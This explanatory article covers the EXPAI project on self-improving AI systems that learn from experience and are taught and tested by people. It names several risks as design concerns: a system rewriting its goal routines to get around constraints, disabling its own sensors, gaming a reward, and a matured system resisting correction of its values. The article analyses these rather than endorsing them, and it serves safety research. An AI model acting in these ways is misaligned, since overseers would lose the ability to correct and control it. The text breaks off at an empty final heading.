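# Experience-based AI (EXPAI): Bas Steunebrink's project on self-improving systems that can be grown safely

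## What was the EXPAI project, and why did it not rely on proofs of safety?

Experience-based AI (EXPAI) was a research project on how to keep an AI system safe while it improves itself. Bas Steunebrink led it at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, with a grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. The name also refers to the kind of system the project studied, which tentatively adds small pieces of knowledge to itself and keeps or drops each one according to experience. Steunebrink wanted people to teach and test such a system as it grew. He thought the field relied too heavily on mathematical proofs of safety made in advance, and much of the argument for EXPAI consists of objections to those proofs.

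The Future of Life Institute (FLI) funded EXPAI through a grant programme it announced in July 2015. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reported that FLI had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, donated by Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. FLI's grant page, *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, lists a recommended amount of $196,650 and one deliverable, a widely applicable "growth control methodology" for steering what a machine turns into as it learns. The proposal described EXPAI as a class of machines that had recently emerged, but readers of the web forum LessWrong who searched for it in 2015 could find nothing published under that name. *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) gave the class its published definition a year later.

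### Recursive self-improvement and the Gödel machine

In recursive self-improvement, a system uses what it already knows to make increasingly better changes to itself. For example, a program that writes software might improve the tool it uses to find errors in code. It can then run the better tool on its own code, find errors it used to miss, and make its next improvement more easily than the last. A chess program that gets stronger with practice is not recursively self-improving, because playing better chess does not help it learn. Recursive self-improvement raises a safety concern because designers can inspect the version they switch on, but the version running a year later may have little in common with it.

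Steunebrink was a postdoctoral researcher at IDSIA in the group of Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had already designed a machine to address this worry with proofs. Steunebrink described this design, the Gödel machine, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A Gödel machine runs two programs in parallel. The Solver does the useful work, and the Searcher looks for improvements to any part of the software, including itself. The Searcher may make a change only when it has a proof that the change will be beneficial in the long run.

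"Pays off" has an exact meaning. The designers supply a utility function, a rule that scores the machine's prospects. In the typical case that Schmidhuber, in *Gödel Machines*, gives, it is the expected sum of all future rewards:

u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here t is the present moment, r the reward at each step and T the end of the machine's life. Before a rewrite, the Searcher must prove that rewriting now yields a higher u than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching further, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite is not worth it. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal. The proofs start from axioms that the designers write at the outset, which must describe the hardware, the initial software, the utility function and how the environment may respond.

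By 2013 Steunebrink had written Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and alter itself, with about 50 million opportunities per second to do so on an ordinary desktop computer. He meant it as a platform for a working Gödel machine, and MIRI was collaborating. But he already doubted that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm", start it and sit back. He said that building safe systems might take a more parental approach, with much interaction, occasional tests as at school, and corrections, which he called "the raising of the machines". As a hedge, he was working on both approaches at once. The 2015 EXPAI proposal favored the parental approach, for three reasons.

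### Proofs and their assumptions

A proof shows that a system will behave in a certain way if certain assumptions hold. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that in a complex, partly observable world, those assumptions will always be idealised, inaccurate and incomplete. Once the system meets a situation that nobody foresaw, the proof no longer guarantees its behaviour. They conclude that such proofs are "worthless" for the system's role in its environment. Steunebrink put it less harshly in an FLI profile, saying that designers "cannot foresee what environments the agent will find itself in" (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*).

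The premise is hard to dispute, but it does not make proofs "worthless". How much a proof depends on the outside world varies with what it proves. A proof that a program cannot overwrite a protected region of its own memory needs accurate axioms about the processor, but none about the world beyond the machine. The Gödel machine also does not need a perfect description of its environment, because Schmidhuber's axioms can specify a set of possible environments. Its proofs may not hold if the real environment is outside that set. An approach based on experience has a similar problem, since a good record in familiar conditions does not guarantee good behavior in unfamiliar ones.

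The 2016 paper takes a milder position a page later, where it calls the experience-based approach "complementary" to proof and allows that parts of an EXPAI system may be open to formal verification. One candidate is the requirement that the system must not be able to modify the routines that generate its subgoals. The paper makes the narrower, well-supported claim that proof cannot be the only foundation, because no system in the real world can have a full set of axioms for both itself and its environment.

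### The Löbian obstacle

The second objection comes from mathematical logic. The proposal says that proof-based systems that rewrite themselves "progressively lose trust in future selves or offspring". In the technical sense used here, one program trusts another if it can prove that the other's actions will be safe.

Suppose a program A controls the valves of a reservoir, and its one rule is to act only after proving from a fixed set of axioms that the action will not cause a flood. One action available to A is handing control to B, a faster program with the same axioms and rule. Can A prove that the handover is safe?

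1. A cannot work out beforehand everything that B will do. If it could, there would be little point in building B. So A has to reason in general terms: whatever B does, B will first have proved it safe.
2. To get from there to "whatever B does will be safe", A needs a further premise, that any action these axioms prove safe really is safe.
3. Löb's theorem stands in the way. As Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it for ordinary arithmetic, if the axioms prove the sentence "if φ is provable, then φ", they already prove φ itself.
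4. A could therefore establish the premise for every action only if its axioms proved every action safe, including opening all the valves during a storm. Axioms that prove this are useless as a guide to safety.
5. A can still vouch for a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can sometimes prove a weaker one reliable. But that successor can vouch only for one that is weaker again, and after enough generations there is little left to reason with.

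Löb's theorem follows from Kurt Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose the axioms prove "if φ is provable, then φ", and add the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system can prove that φ is not provable from the original axioms, which is the same as proving that the added assumption causes no contradiction. The enlarged system has then proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it must be inconsistent. This means that "φ is false" contradicts the original axioms, so those axioms prove φ.

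The name "Löbian obstacle" comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). They studied agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Steunebrink and colleagues acknowledge that people were looking for ways around the obstacle. They cite work on self-reference by one of these people, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, who won a grant in the same FLI round.

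*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives the most direct later answer, which is to drop the demand for certainty. It starts from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. This does not show that such agents trust their successors, so the paper sketches theorems intended to show that they do. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would be in.

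The first theorem concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. If payoffs depend only on outward behaviour, the agent never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything at once has no later self whose reasoning it needs to trust. The second theorem covers an agent that decides case by case, and it needs the extra assumption that, in effect, the agent believes its own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

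The obstacle remains for systems that require proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still holds that it rules out full certification of a successor, and accepts approximate trust over a limited period instead. So the proposal was right about agents that require a proof, within their own system, that their successors are sound, but it was too sweeping if it meant every formal treatment of self-trust. FLI's summary uses the verbs "fix/circumvent/trivialize" to describe how EXPAI handles the obstacle. Only "circumvent" is accurate, because a system that never tries to prove its successors safe avoids the obstacle without gaining the guarantee a proof would give.

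### The cost of finding a provable rewrite

Steunebrink and colleagues complain that most researchers at the time took a proposed change as given and asked whether the system would still have some desired property afterwards, leaving aside where the proposal comes from. A proof-based system must find a beneficial change and also prove that it is beneficial. To do this, it needs either very powerful axioms, which require tremendous foresight from the designers, or an intractably long search.

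Schmidhuber concedes that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove, and that a realistic one cannot benefit from improvements whose proofs exceed its time and memory. He replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". This is the weakest point in his defence, because people often adopt useful changes by trying them, without proof.

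Later work has mostly followed Steunebrink in relying on experience rather than proofs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that, in practice, most changes cannot be proven beneficial. Even a seemingly obvious improvement, such as giving a coding program an extra testing tool, may help in one setup and confuse the program in another. So their system rewrites its own code and tests each new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent.

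*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on automatic gates that accept or reject proposed changes. If the programs being checked are unrestricted, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs a program that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that accepts only proved improvements avoids false approvals, provided its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements.

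But the same paper also shows how replacing proof with tests can go wrong. Suppose a program is tested on ten tasks with a time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly to score. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates, the test score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from ten to five. The gate approved every update, and no cheating was involved. Moser and colleagues did not examine EXPAI, which makes far smaller changes and has people judge the results, and they note that their impossibility theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a human. Still, in their example, requiring a valid proof that an update would not reduce the number of tasks the program could solve would have stopped the first update.

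Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate approach in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replacing the proof with a statistical certificate. Each accepted change uses part of a fixed risk budget, which keeps the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement below a level the user sets. The guarantee depends on valid tests and covers only the objective they measure. Proof search has also become less difficult than it looked in 2015. Levine describes AI systems that contribute to mathematical discovery and often produce machine-checkable proofs. This helps with the search but not with the other half of the objection, which concerns the axioms.

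### A proof about the wrong goal

A footnote in the 2016 paper contains a fourth worry, which may be the most serious. A Gödel machine evaluates every rewrite by the utility function it received at the start. It might optimise itself perfectly towards that function, "but what if this utility function itself is flawed?" According to the footnote, designers and teachers lack the wisdom to get it right the first time.

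Better logic would not solve this problem, because the proofs would all be correct. Levine gives a small-scale example in which a mathematical tool produces a valid formal proof of a weaker statement than its user intended. EXPAI's remedy is to let people revise the goals and constraints while the system runs. This helps if they notice the flaw in time, but tests designed around the same mistaken goal may not reveal it. A system that learns from experience can also pursue a badly chosen goal, so the problem is not limited to systems that rely on proofs.

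### The 2017 dispute over "verifiable safety"

Steunebrink made this argument at the Future of Life Institute's Beneficial AI conference in Asilomar, California, in January 2017, where participants were to agree on a set of principles for AI. According to FLI, the organisers drafted a list, surveyed attendees about it, and revised it heavily before the meeting. Draft principle 10 required any AI system that modifies algorithms, including its own, to preserve the "verifiable safety" of the whole resulting system.

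In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, his slides for a workshop at the conference, Steunebrink (2017) called this approach "wrong and unsafe", but he did not explain why there. Judging by the 2016 paper, he probably thought that a certificate for a whole system encourages misplaced trust because it rests on assumptions that will fail in the real world. Such a rule would also be hard to apply to a system that constantly makes small changes to itself, if every change required checking the whole system again. But "verifiable" could be read loosely to include the repeated testing that Steunebrink was proposing, as well as formal proof. On that reading, the draft was closer to his position than he acknowledged.

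The revised wording dropped verification and called for "strict safety and control measures" on systems whose self-improvement could lead to exponential growth in quality or quantity. Steunebrink objected to that as well. He thought it mattered most that the AI itself come to see how a series of steps can end in a breach of its ethical constraints. The California Legislature's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) reproduces the final text as principle 22. That text changes "exponentially" to "rapidly" and keeps the strict measures, but does not mention verification or understanding.

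## How does an EXPAI system change itself, and why was that thought to be safe?

An EXPAI system changes itself by gaining and losing granules, which are very small units of knowledge. It never replaces a large part of its program at once, whereas a Gödel machine may. Each new granule begins with almost no influence on the system's behavior and gains influence only as its predictions come true. Steunebrink and colleagues thought this made proofs in advance unnecessary, since experience would expose a bad change before it could do much damage. Their reasoning is persuasive for errors in the system's knowledge, but much less so for harmful actions.

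### The parts of the system

A hypothetical robot that delivers parcels in an office building can serve as an example, though the project did not build one. People give the robot requirements, which are either goals or constraints. A goal describes a state of the world to bring about, such as a parcel lying on a certain desk. A constraint describes a state to avoid, such as the robot touching a person. Either description may leave things out. The robot breaks a constraint as soon as the world matches the forbidden description, even if its sensors miss the event.

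A drive is a goal set by a person. A drive such as "deliver the post" is too general to use as a motor command, so the robot must work out subgoals for itself. Designers could avoid this only by specifying every action in advance, and a machine programmed that fully would not need intelligence. Any system with constraints must also have a drive to keep its knowledge of the world up to date, because otherwise it could avoid detecting violations of them by not looking.

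A granule links two patterns, roughly in the form "if A, then B", and the robot can use it in both directions. Take the granule "pressing the call button brings the lift". The robot can use it forwards to predict that the lift will come once it has pressed the button, or backwards to make pressing the button a subgoal when it needs the lift. Granules also form chains. To take a parcel to the fourth floor, the robot must be in the lift, so the lift must come, so the robot must press the button. Its arm can do that directly, so the chain ends there and the robot acts. The designers supply a small starting set of granules, called the seed, and the robot has to learn the rest.

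The controller is the fixed procedure that connects granules to goals. It ranks possible subgoals by value, which depends on the requirements, and by confidence, which depends on how well the granules behind them have predicted so far. Because computing power is limited, the controller ignores subgoals that score low on either measure.

AERA, the working system from which the EXPAI idea came, does this with simple arithmetic. As Eric Nivel, Thórisson, Steunebrink and others describe in a 2013 technical report, it multiplies together the reliabilities of all the granules in the chain that produced a subgoal. Three granules with a reliability of 0.8 each give about 0.51, so a long chain of doubtful granules rarely leads to action. AERA also considers the goal's urgency, which rises as its deadline approaches.

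### Five properties of every change

In his 2017 slides, Steunebrink listed five properties that every self-modification must have, under the abbreviation FATRR:

- Fine-grained: the unit of change is a single granule, never a large block of code.
- Additive: the system puts a new granule beside the old ones and does not overwrite them. To adjust a granule, it adds a new version and deletes the old one.
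- Tentative: a new granule starts with very low confidence.
- Rated over time: the system keeps score of a granule's predictions as experience accumulates.
- Revertible: the system can take the granule out again.

Revertibility addresses a worry Steunebrink had raised in his interview with MIRI, that a program altering its own running software might disable itself and "there may be no way back".

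### The life of a granule

Suppose the robot reaches the lift one morning and finds it already waiting, which none of its granules predicted. An unexpected success, like a failed prediction, makes the system look for an explanation. AERA searches a record of recent events, sets aside those its granules already handle, and builds candidate granules from the rest, using the rule of thumb that earlier events cause later ones. Nivel, Steunebrink and colleagues say this is much closer to guessing than to proving. That morning the robot had sent its call signal early, from the mailroom, and had taken the left-hand corridor. Both were unusual, so AERA adds one granule for each.

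At first these granules may only predict. AERA treats any granule with a low rating this way and keeps its predictions silent, so that other granules cannot build on them. It rates each granule with a formula:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

The added 1 lowers the score of granules with a short record, so one correct prediction out of one gives only 0.5. After ten predictions each, the early-call granule has nine correct, for a score of 9/11, or 0.82, and the corridor granule has three, for a score of 3/11, or 0.27. Suppose the designers require a score of 0.6 for a granule to propose subgoals and 0.3 for it to be kept. The robot then deletes the corridor granule, keeps the early-call granule, and begins to call the lift from the mailroom on purpose.

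A granule can also return to silent prediction. If the lift breaks down, the early-call granule starts to fail and goes silent when its score drops below 0.6, though it can recover after the repair. A long record would slow this down, because a granule with 900 correct predictions out of 1,000 would still score 0.89 after ten failures in a row. AERA therefore bases the switch on a fixed number of predictions instead of the full record.

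If granules stay reliable, the system may compress them, either by forming a more general rule or by compiling a chain of them into fast machine code. *Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (Steunebrink, Koutník and colleagues, 2013) compares compilation to practice at tying shoelaces. A beginner who needs ten seconds for a knot can get down to three without learning anything new about knots. AERA can move the original granules to disk and restore them if the compiled version starts to malfunction. But compiled code is a black box, and the system compiles the granules it relies on most, so its most influential knowledge may be the hardest for people to inspect.

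If the system relied on surprises alone, granules about things the robot rarely does would seldom be tested. Curiosity is meant to fill this gap. The system picks out an uncertain granule, or guesses at a generalisation, and sets itself a goal that will test it.

The 2013 paper suggests testing a doubtful granule by adopting its "if" part as a goal. The robot would then take the left-hand corridor just to find out whether the lift is waiting, so an unproven granule would have changed where it goes. This complicates the case for safety, because according to the 2016 paper, the system will eventually delete unsupported granules "without ever having affected the external behavior of the system". Goals set by people take priority over curiosity, but only if the system foresees the conflict. Steunebrink and colleagues recognised the danger in 2013 and wanted exploration to be supervised, for instance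 by a person close to a delicate robot's kill switch.

### The argument for recursive self-improvement

Steunebrink and colleagues argue in eight steps that such a system is capable of recursive self-improvement:

1. The world has regularities that a system can exploit, and it is not too deceptive or adversarial, especially while a teacher guards the system in its early stages.
2. Granules represent all knowledge and skills in small, uniform pieces, and they fully determine behaviour.
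3. Separate processes add, delete and compress granules.
4. Curiosity gives the system goals of its own, which it pursues unless they conflict with goals that people have set.
5. From steps 2 and 3, learning amounts to comprehensive self-modification, and it continues throughout the system's life.
6. From steps 1 and 4, the system keeps gathering good experience.
7. From steps 5 and 6, the system improves itself.
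8. The system runs continuously, and its controller always applies the best current know-how to human-set goals and to curiosity. So the self-improvement is recursive.

In *About Understanding and Values*, his slides for a talk, Steunebrink calls the same steps a proof. Steps 2 to 4 describe the design, so a builder can make them true. Step 1 is an assumption about the world, and part of it is unavoidable, since no learner can do better than act at random in a random world. The part about deception is a bigger problem. The 2016 paper opens by calling for evidence that a system will stick to its purpose in "underspecified and adversarial circumstances", and it rejects proofs because their assumptions fail in the real world, but it then assumes that the world is not too adversarial. A teacher can protect a young system, but step 8 covers the system's whole life. For example, a thief could make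 a side entrance the fastest route for a few weeks, and the granules that favour it would get high ratings.

Step 8 has a different weakness, because continuous improvement need not be recursive. Ordinary self-improvement soon brings diminishing returns, as Yampolskiy notes in *Analysis of Types of Self-Improving Software* (2015). His example is a program that speeds up other programs and then works on its own code. It might gain 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, they would total about 24 percent. An EXPAI system could level off in the same way, because it changes only its granules. The controller stays fixed, and in AERA so do the basic procedures for learning.

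Steunebrink and colleagues answer that the controller and the granules form a positive feedback loop. Better granules lead to better subgoals, which give the system more experience relevant to its requirements, from which it learns better granules. The delivery robot, for instance, cannot learn the layout of the fourth floor until it can use the lift. The loop is a good reason to expect later changes to build on earlier ones, but we can't tell from it how long the gains will continue. Yampolskiy points out that when the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI systems could design ever more capable successors, he had to assume that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. The eight steps do not include this assumption.

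Earlier attempts give some reason for doubt. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes half a century of learning programs that "run out of steam", including Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning people wanted. One explanation is that every learner needs built-in assumptions, and the assumptions that make it fast also limit what it can learn. AERA, for example, can directly learn only linear relationships between quantities, and has to approximate anything more complicated by applying linear ones repeatedly.

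Hall is nevertheless optimistic. He argues that individual scientists have limited memories and lifespans, but science as a whole has no apparent upper bound on what it can learn. This helps EXPAI by suggesting that accumulated knowledge can take a learner well beyond its built-in abilities. However, Hall also suspects that a mind must reach some threshold before this works, and that the average person may fall just short of it. The eight steps don't show that a system grown from a small seed would reach that threshold. The argument makes it plausible that an EXPAI system would get better at changing itself for a while, but it doesn't support Steunebrink and colleagues' further conclusion that such a system can grow into an artificial general intelligence.

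### Sound knowledge and safe action

The eight steps concern what the system can do, and the argument for its safety is much shorter. Steunebrink and colleagues say that additions are safe without proof because granules are small, start with low confidence and capture patterns the system has observed. They then distinguish two ways a change can be sound. It has "epistemological integrity" if it does not break useful knowledge and skills the system already has, and "action integrity" if it does not lead to acts that violate people's constraints. They acknowledge that the two require different measures.

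Their reasons for calling additions safe mostly support epistemological integrity. A new granule leaves the old ones in place, and if it predicts badly it never gains much influence. But accurate prediction does not secure action integrity, because a system can use correct knowledge in harmful ways. Suppose the robot learns that people step aside when it drives straight at them. The granule is right nearly every time, so it gets a high rating. The robot then drives at people to save time, and someone who walks with a stick falls while trying to step aside.

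A small change can also have a large effect. For example, a robot that can already open fire doors can start setting off the alarm several times a day after adding just one granule, which encodes that the route through those doors is shorter.

Experience is also a poor guide to rare harms. If an action causes harm with probability p each time, independently of the other times, the chance of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a harm with a 1 in 1,000 chance, over 100 trials, that is

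0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

So a robot that tried the action 100 times would see no harm about 90 percent of the time. It would need roughly 3,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the harm at least once. After 100 harmless trials, a granule predicting that the action is harmless could score 100/101, or 0.99, under AERA's formula. If a thousand robots each took the action 100 times, they would cause about 100 accidents between them.

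An accident would at least count as a failed prediction and set off a search for an explanation, so the robot might learn from a single case. But the formula gives the same weight to a wrong prediction whether it injures someone or makes a parcel late. The robot can delete the granule afterwards, but only once someone has been hurt.

### Safeguards against forbidden acts

In addition to the protection that ratings provide, an EXPAI system must simulate the consequences of a subgoal before committing to it and check them for conflicts with its requirements and with goals it has already accepted. A robot about to drive at a group of people could predict a collision and choose another route. But the simulation uses the system's own granules, so the system cannot predict a kind of harm that none of them covers.

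AERA's version has further limits. It runs simulations only as long as time allows. If it predicts that a subgoal will make another goal fail, it drops the subgoal only if the threatened goal has a higher expected value than the goal the subgoal serves. Designers can write a constraint into AERA as a top-level goal, but AERA would still weigh it against other goals, so they would have to give it enough weight that no delivery, however urgent, could override it.

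People can also update the requirements while the system is running, for instance to add a constraint after a near miss. This works only if the system cannot modify the routines that generate its subgoals. Otherwise it could accept the new constraint and then change itself so that the constraint had no effect. The 2016 design therefore prevents the system from modifying those routines. Nivel, Steunebrink and colleagues similarly argue that an AERA system that could rewrite how it manages its own motivations might get around its designers' constraints.

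Locking these routines also locks in any mistakes in them. An AERA drive can be something that no sensor detects, like "keep operating successfully", so the designers hand-write a granule that ties it to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. If the robot finds a way to get the reward without doing the job, the protected routines will keep steering it towards the reward until a person notices and changes the requirements.

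Steunebrink did not think that shielding the controller from modification was enough. In his talk he argued that a system can understand a constraint without being compelled to respect it. He wanted the system to have "meta-values" that would make its values persist, and he wanted its understanding of each value to become stable. He expected it to accept new constraints readily when young and less readily as it matured, until even people could not easily give it tasks that violated its values. This would help against misuse, but it is hard to reconcile with requirements that people can revise at any time. If the teachers had chosen a bad constraint, the mature system might resist correction.

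Software protection cannot cover everything either. Steunebrink and colleagues explain in a footnote that the system cannot delete its drive to keep its knowledge up to date, but they admit that careful implementation cannot prevent more sophisticated ways of bypassing drives, such as "hardware self-surgery". For example, a robot that could open its own casing might disconnect its collision sensor. For this danger they relied on Test Theory, their planned method for measuring whether a growing system understands its requirements and has come to value them.

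## How were people to teach and test such a system?

For Test Theory, Steunebrink and colleagues pictured periods of teaching and play with tests in between, as at school. They thought the work would differ greatly from a schoolteacher's. A child arrives with a working brain, ready to understand things and adopt values, but people raising an EXPAI system would be developing and testing its "brain" at the same time. They would also still be deciding what to require of it, so a poor result might mean the requirements were wrong.

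### The parts of a test

A test has five parts:

- Requirements: the goals and constraints that make up the task.
- An agent: the system that takes the test.
- Pressure: conditions that make it hard to finish the task without breaking a constraint.
- A stakeholder: the person who judges the agent's performance.
- Consequences: what the stakeholder decides about the agent's future.

Suppose a building manager gives the delivery robot 30 minutes to take ten parcels to the fourth floor without touching anyone. Afterwards the manager can put the robot to work, send it back for more lessons, scrap it and have the designers start again, or change the requirements. If the robot meets every requirement but stacks the parcels in front of a fire exit, more lessons on the same requirements would not help, and the manager needs to add a constraint about exits.

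Steunebrink and colleagues treat the agent's performance and the consequences of the test separately, because the requirements may be at fault. They do not say how well a system must perform before it is ready for use.

### Pressure

Some requirements, such as the 30-minute limit, apply only during the test. Others always apply, and the 2016 paper gives staying alive and not harming humans as examples. An agent is under pressure when it can complete the task only by coming close to breaking both kinds of requirement.

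Putting the agent under pressure shows which requirement it gives up first. With plenty of time, a robot that puts people's safety first and a robot that puts punctuality first might both wait for a crowded corridor to clear. With five minutes left and four parcels to deliver, the first will be late and the second will push through the crowd. If the manager sets a deadline that no robot could meet safely, being late is the right result, so the manager cannot mark the test on punctuality alone.

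Pressure could also make rare harms easier to find. If it raised the chance of a harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, testers would need 59 trials instead of about 3,000 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. But testers would have to guess which conditions make the harm more likely, and this requires some of the foresight that Steunebrink thought designers lacked. Because failures under pressure can hurt people, Steunebrink and colleagues would begin with situations where failure would do little harm. The manager might fill the corridor with padded dummies before letting the robot move among staff.

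### Three patterns of failure

Testers can also look at how an agent fails. They increase the interference, for example by adding noise or cutting the agent's computing resources, and watch its performance. Steunebrink and colleagues describe three patterns:

- Gradual decline: as the corridor fills up, the robot delivers fewer and fewer parcels, and anyone watching can see it struggling.
- Sudden failure: the robot drives normally until the corridor reaches a certain level of crowding, then hits someone.
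- Sudden failure with a warning: the robot keeps performing well for longer, and its performance still collapses at some point, but it has already reported that it is losing confidence in its ability to keep to its requirements.

A robot that fails abruptly can still earn trust if it gives a warning first, because people then have time to step in. Steunebrink and colleagues expected such warnings only from a system that understands its surroundings well enough to recognise interference. They contrasted such a system with image classifiers that identified a few orange stripes as a baseball with very high confidence.

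The warning's reliability depends on the system's confidence ratings. These are based on past predictions, so a kind of interference that the system has never met may not lower any of them until something has gone wrong. Testers could check the ratings by comparing them with results. If the robot reports 90 percent confidence on each of 100 deliveries, about 90 of them should succeed. A robot that passes this check in ordinary crowds could still be overconfident during a fire drill.

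### What counts as understanding

Test Theory depends on measuring understanding, which the 2016 paper explains with a picture of an upside-down table. If someone asks an agent whether this is a table, a plain yes or no shows very little understanding. A better answer would be that it could serve as a table if someone turned it over, since people use tables to keep things off the ground. The agent would show still more understanding if it worked out for itself that it could climb on a table to reach something high up. Steunebrink and colleagues summarise a high level of understanding as knowing how to make a thing, destroy it, and use it in both common and new ways.

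*About Understanding*, a companion paper by Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, sets out the theory behind this. It defines an agent's understanding of something by the quality of its models, the pieces of knowledge it uses to predict, explain and plan. The models should be accurate and complete, covering all the parts of the thing and the relations between them, as well as its relations to the outside world. For example, a robot might know exactly how a lift's buttons and doors work but not that people queue for it at noon, in which case it would understand the lift's workings but little about its place in the building.

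They propose four ways to probe understanding, and would score each from 0 to 1:

1. Prediction is the weakest evidence, because an agent can predict from correlations alone. A robot might learn that the lift comes soon after people gather in front of it, without knowing that one of them has pressed the button.
2. Reaching goals requires knowledge of causes. If the robot tries to summon the lift by gathering people in front of it, it will fail. Thórisson and colleagues would ask the agent for a workable plan, since carrying the plan out also tests how well it controls its own body.
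3. Explanation is stronger evidence again, because an agent can sometimes reach a goal through a "hack" or a "back door" without a proper grasp of the causes.
4. Re-creation means producing a model detailed enough to reproduce the thing's essential features. Here they cite a note that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard, saying that he did not understand what he could not create.

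A thorough test would use all four. Thórisson and colleagues considered the two more demanding ones, explanation and re-creation, only partially demonstrated in AERA.

The four probes measure only what an agent knows, so a pickpocket who understood how people notice theft would score well on them. The theory allows for this gap between knowledge and conduct because it treats meaning separately from understanding. In the paper, an event's meaning for an agent consists of the implications that bear on the agent's goals. An announcement that an airport gate has closed means something different to a traveller who is already through it than to one who is not. A wet-floor sign has little meaning for a robot unless one of its goals or constraints concerns people slipping. Testers would therefore need the four probes to find out whether the robot can foresee an injury, and pressure tests to find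 out whether it will act to avoid one.

### A theory of tasks

A test result is hard to interpret if nobody knows how difficult the test was. Aircraft engineers can change the wind speed in a simulation and know how that affects the aircraft. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, pointed out that AI researchers had nothing similar. They wanted a theory that would let testers build variations on a task, compare different tasks, and estimate the time and energy each needs.

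Their example is a car on a frictionless surface. In SI units, it has a mass of 2 kg, stands still at position 2 m, and carries 10 joules (J) of energy. It must pass position 10 m in under 5 seconds with some energy left. The controller can read only the position and can change only the power, from 0 to 10 joules per second (J/s). If it holds the power steady at P, basic physics gives the time t that it needs:

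1. With no friction, all the energy spent becomes energy of motion, so ½ × 2 × v² = P × t. The speed is therefore v = √(P × t).
2. Adding up the speed over time gives the distance, ⅔ × √P × t^1.5.
3. The car has to cover 8 m. Setting the distance to 8 and rearranging gives t³ = 144 / P.

At 0.15 J/s, t³ is 960, so the trip takes 9.865 seconds. At 1.5 J/s, t³ is 96 and the trip takes about 4.58 seconds. Full power needs a separate calculation, because the energy runs out after one second. By then the car has travelled 2.108 m and is moving at 3.162 m/s. It coasts the other 5.892 m in 1.863 seconds, for a total of 2.863 seconds.

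| Power | Time | Energy left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 J/s until the energy runs out | 2.863 s | 0 J | Breaks the energy limit |
| 0.15 J/s | 9.865 s | 8.52 J | Misses the deadline |
| 1.5 J/s | about 4.58 s | about 3.1 J | Meets both limits |

Thórisson and colleagues present the full-power solution as the fastest trip and the 0.15 J/s solution as an example of saving energy, but neither completes the task under the limits they set. The full-power trip needs only a small correction. If the controller cuts the power after 0.99 seconds, the car still arrives in about 2.87 seconds with 0.1 J left.

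A tester can use the same arithmetic to measure pressure. At steady power, the car meets both limits only between about 1.15 and 2.64 J/s. That is about 15 percent of the available range, so a controller that picked a setting at random would succeed about 15 percent of the time. If the tester cuts the deadline to 4 seconds, the range shrinks to between 2.25 and 2.64 J/s and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Thórisson and colleagues suggest measuring difficulty by this kind of ratio, of successful action sequences to all possible ones, and add that the ratios multiply when small tasks follow one another. A random controller would have about a 2 percent chance of completing two of the 15 percent tasks in a row.

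Testers could then make the task harder in controlled ways, by adding friction, wind or hills, making the position sensor less precise, or requiring the car to stop at the end. They could also compare two systems that had taken different tests, which would matter for machines meant to do many kinds of work. As Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues (2016) argue in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, performance on one specialised task is a poor measure of a machine that must handle tasks its designers did not foresee.

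The example works because six numbers describe everything relevant about the car. Thórisson and colleagues concede that even washing dishes or going out to buy bread would need a very large model, and they say the theory did not exist yet. Safety requirements add a further difficulty. "Pass position 10" is easy to write as a condition on measurable quantities, but "do not frighten anyone" is not, so a tester cannot calculate how close a robot has come to breaking that constraint. Progress was slow, and in a 2020–21 master's thesis that outlined a theory of tasks based on cause and effect, Belenchia wrote that few tests, if any, existed to verify that a learning system understands causes.

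### The deadline for teaching values

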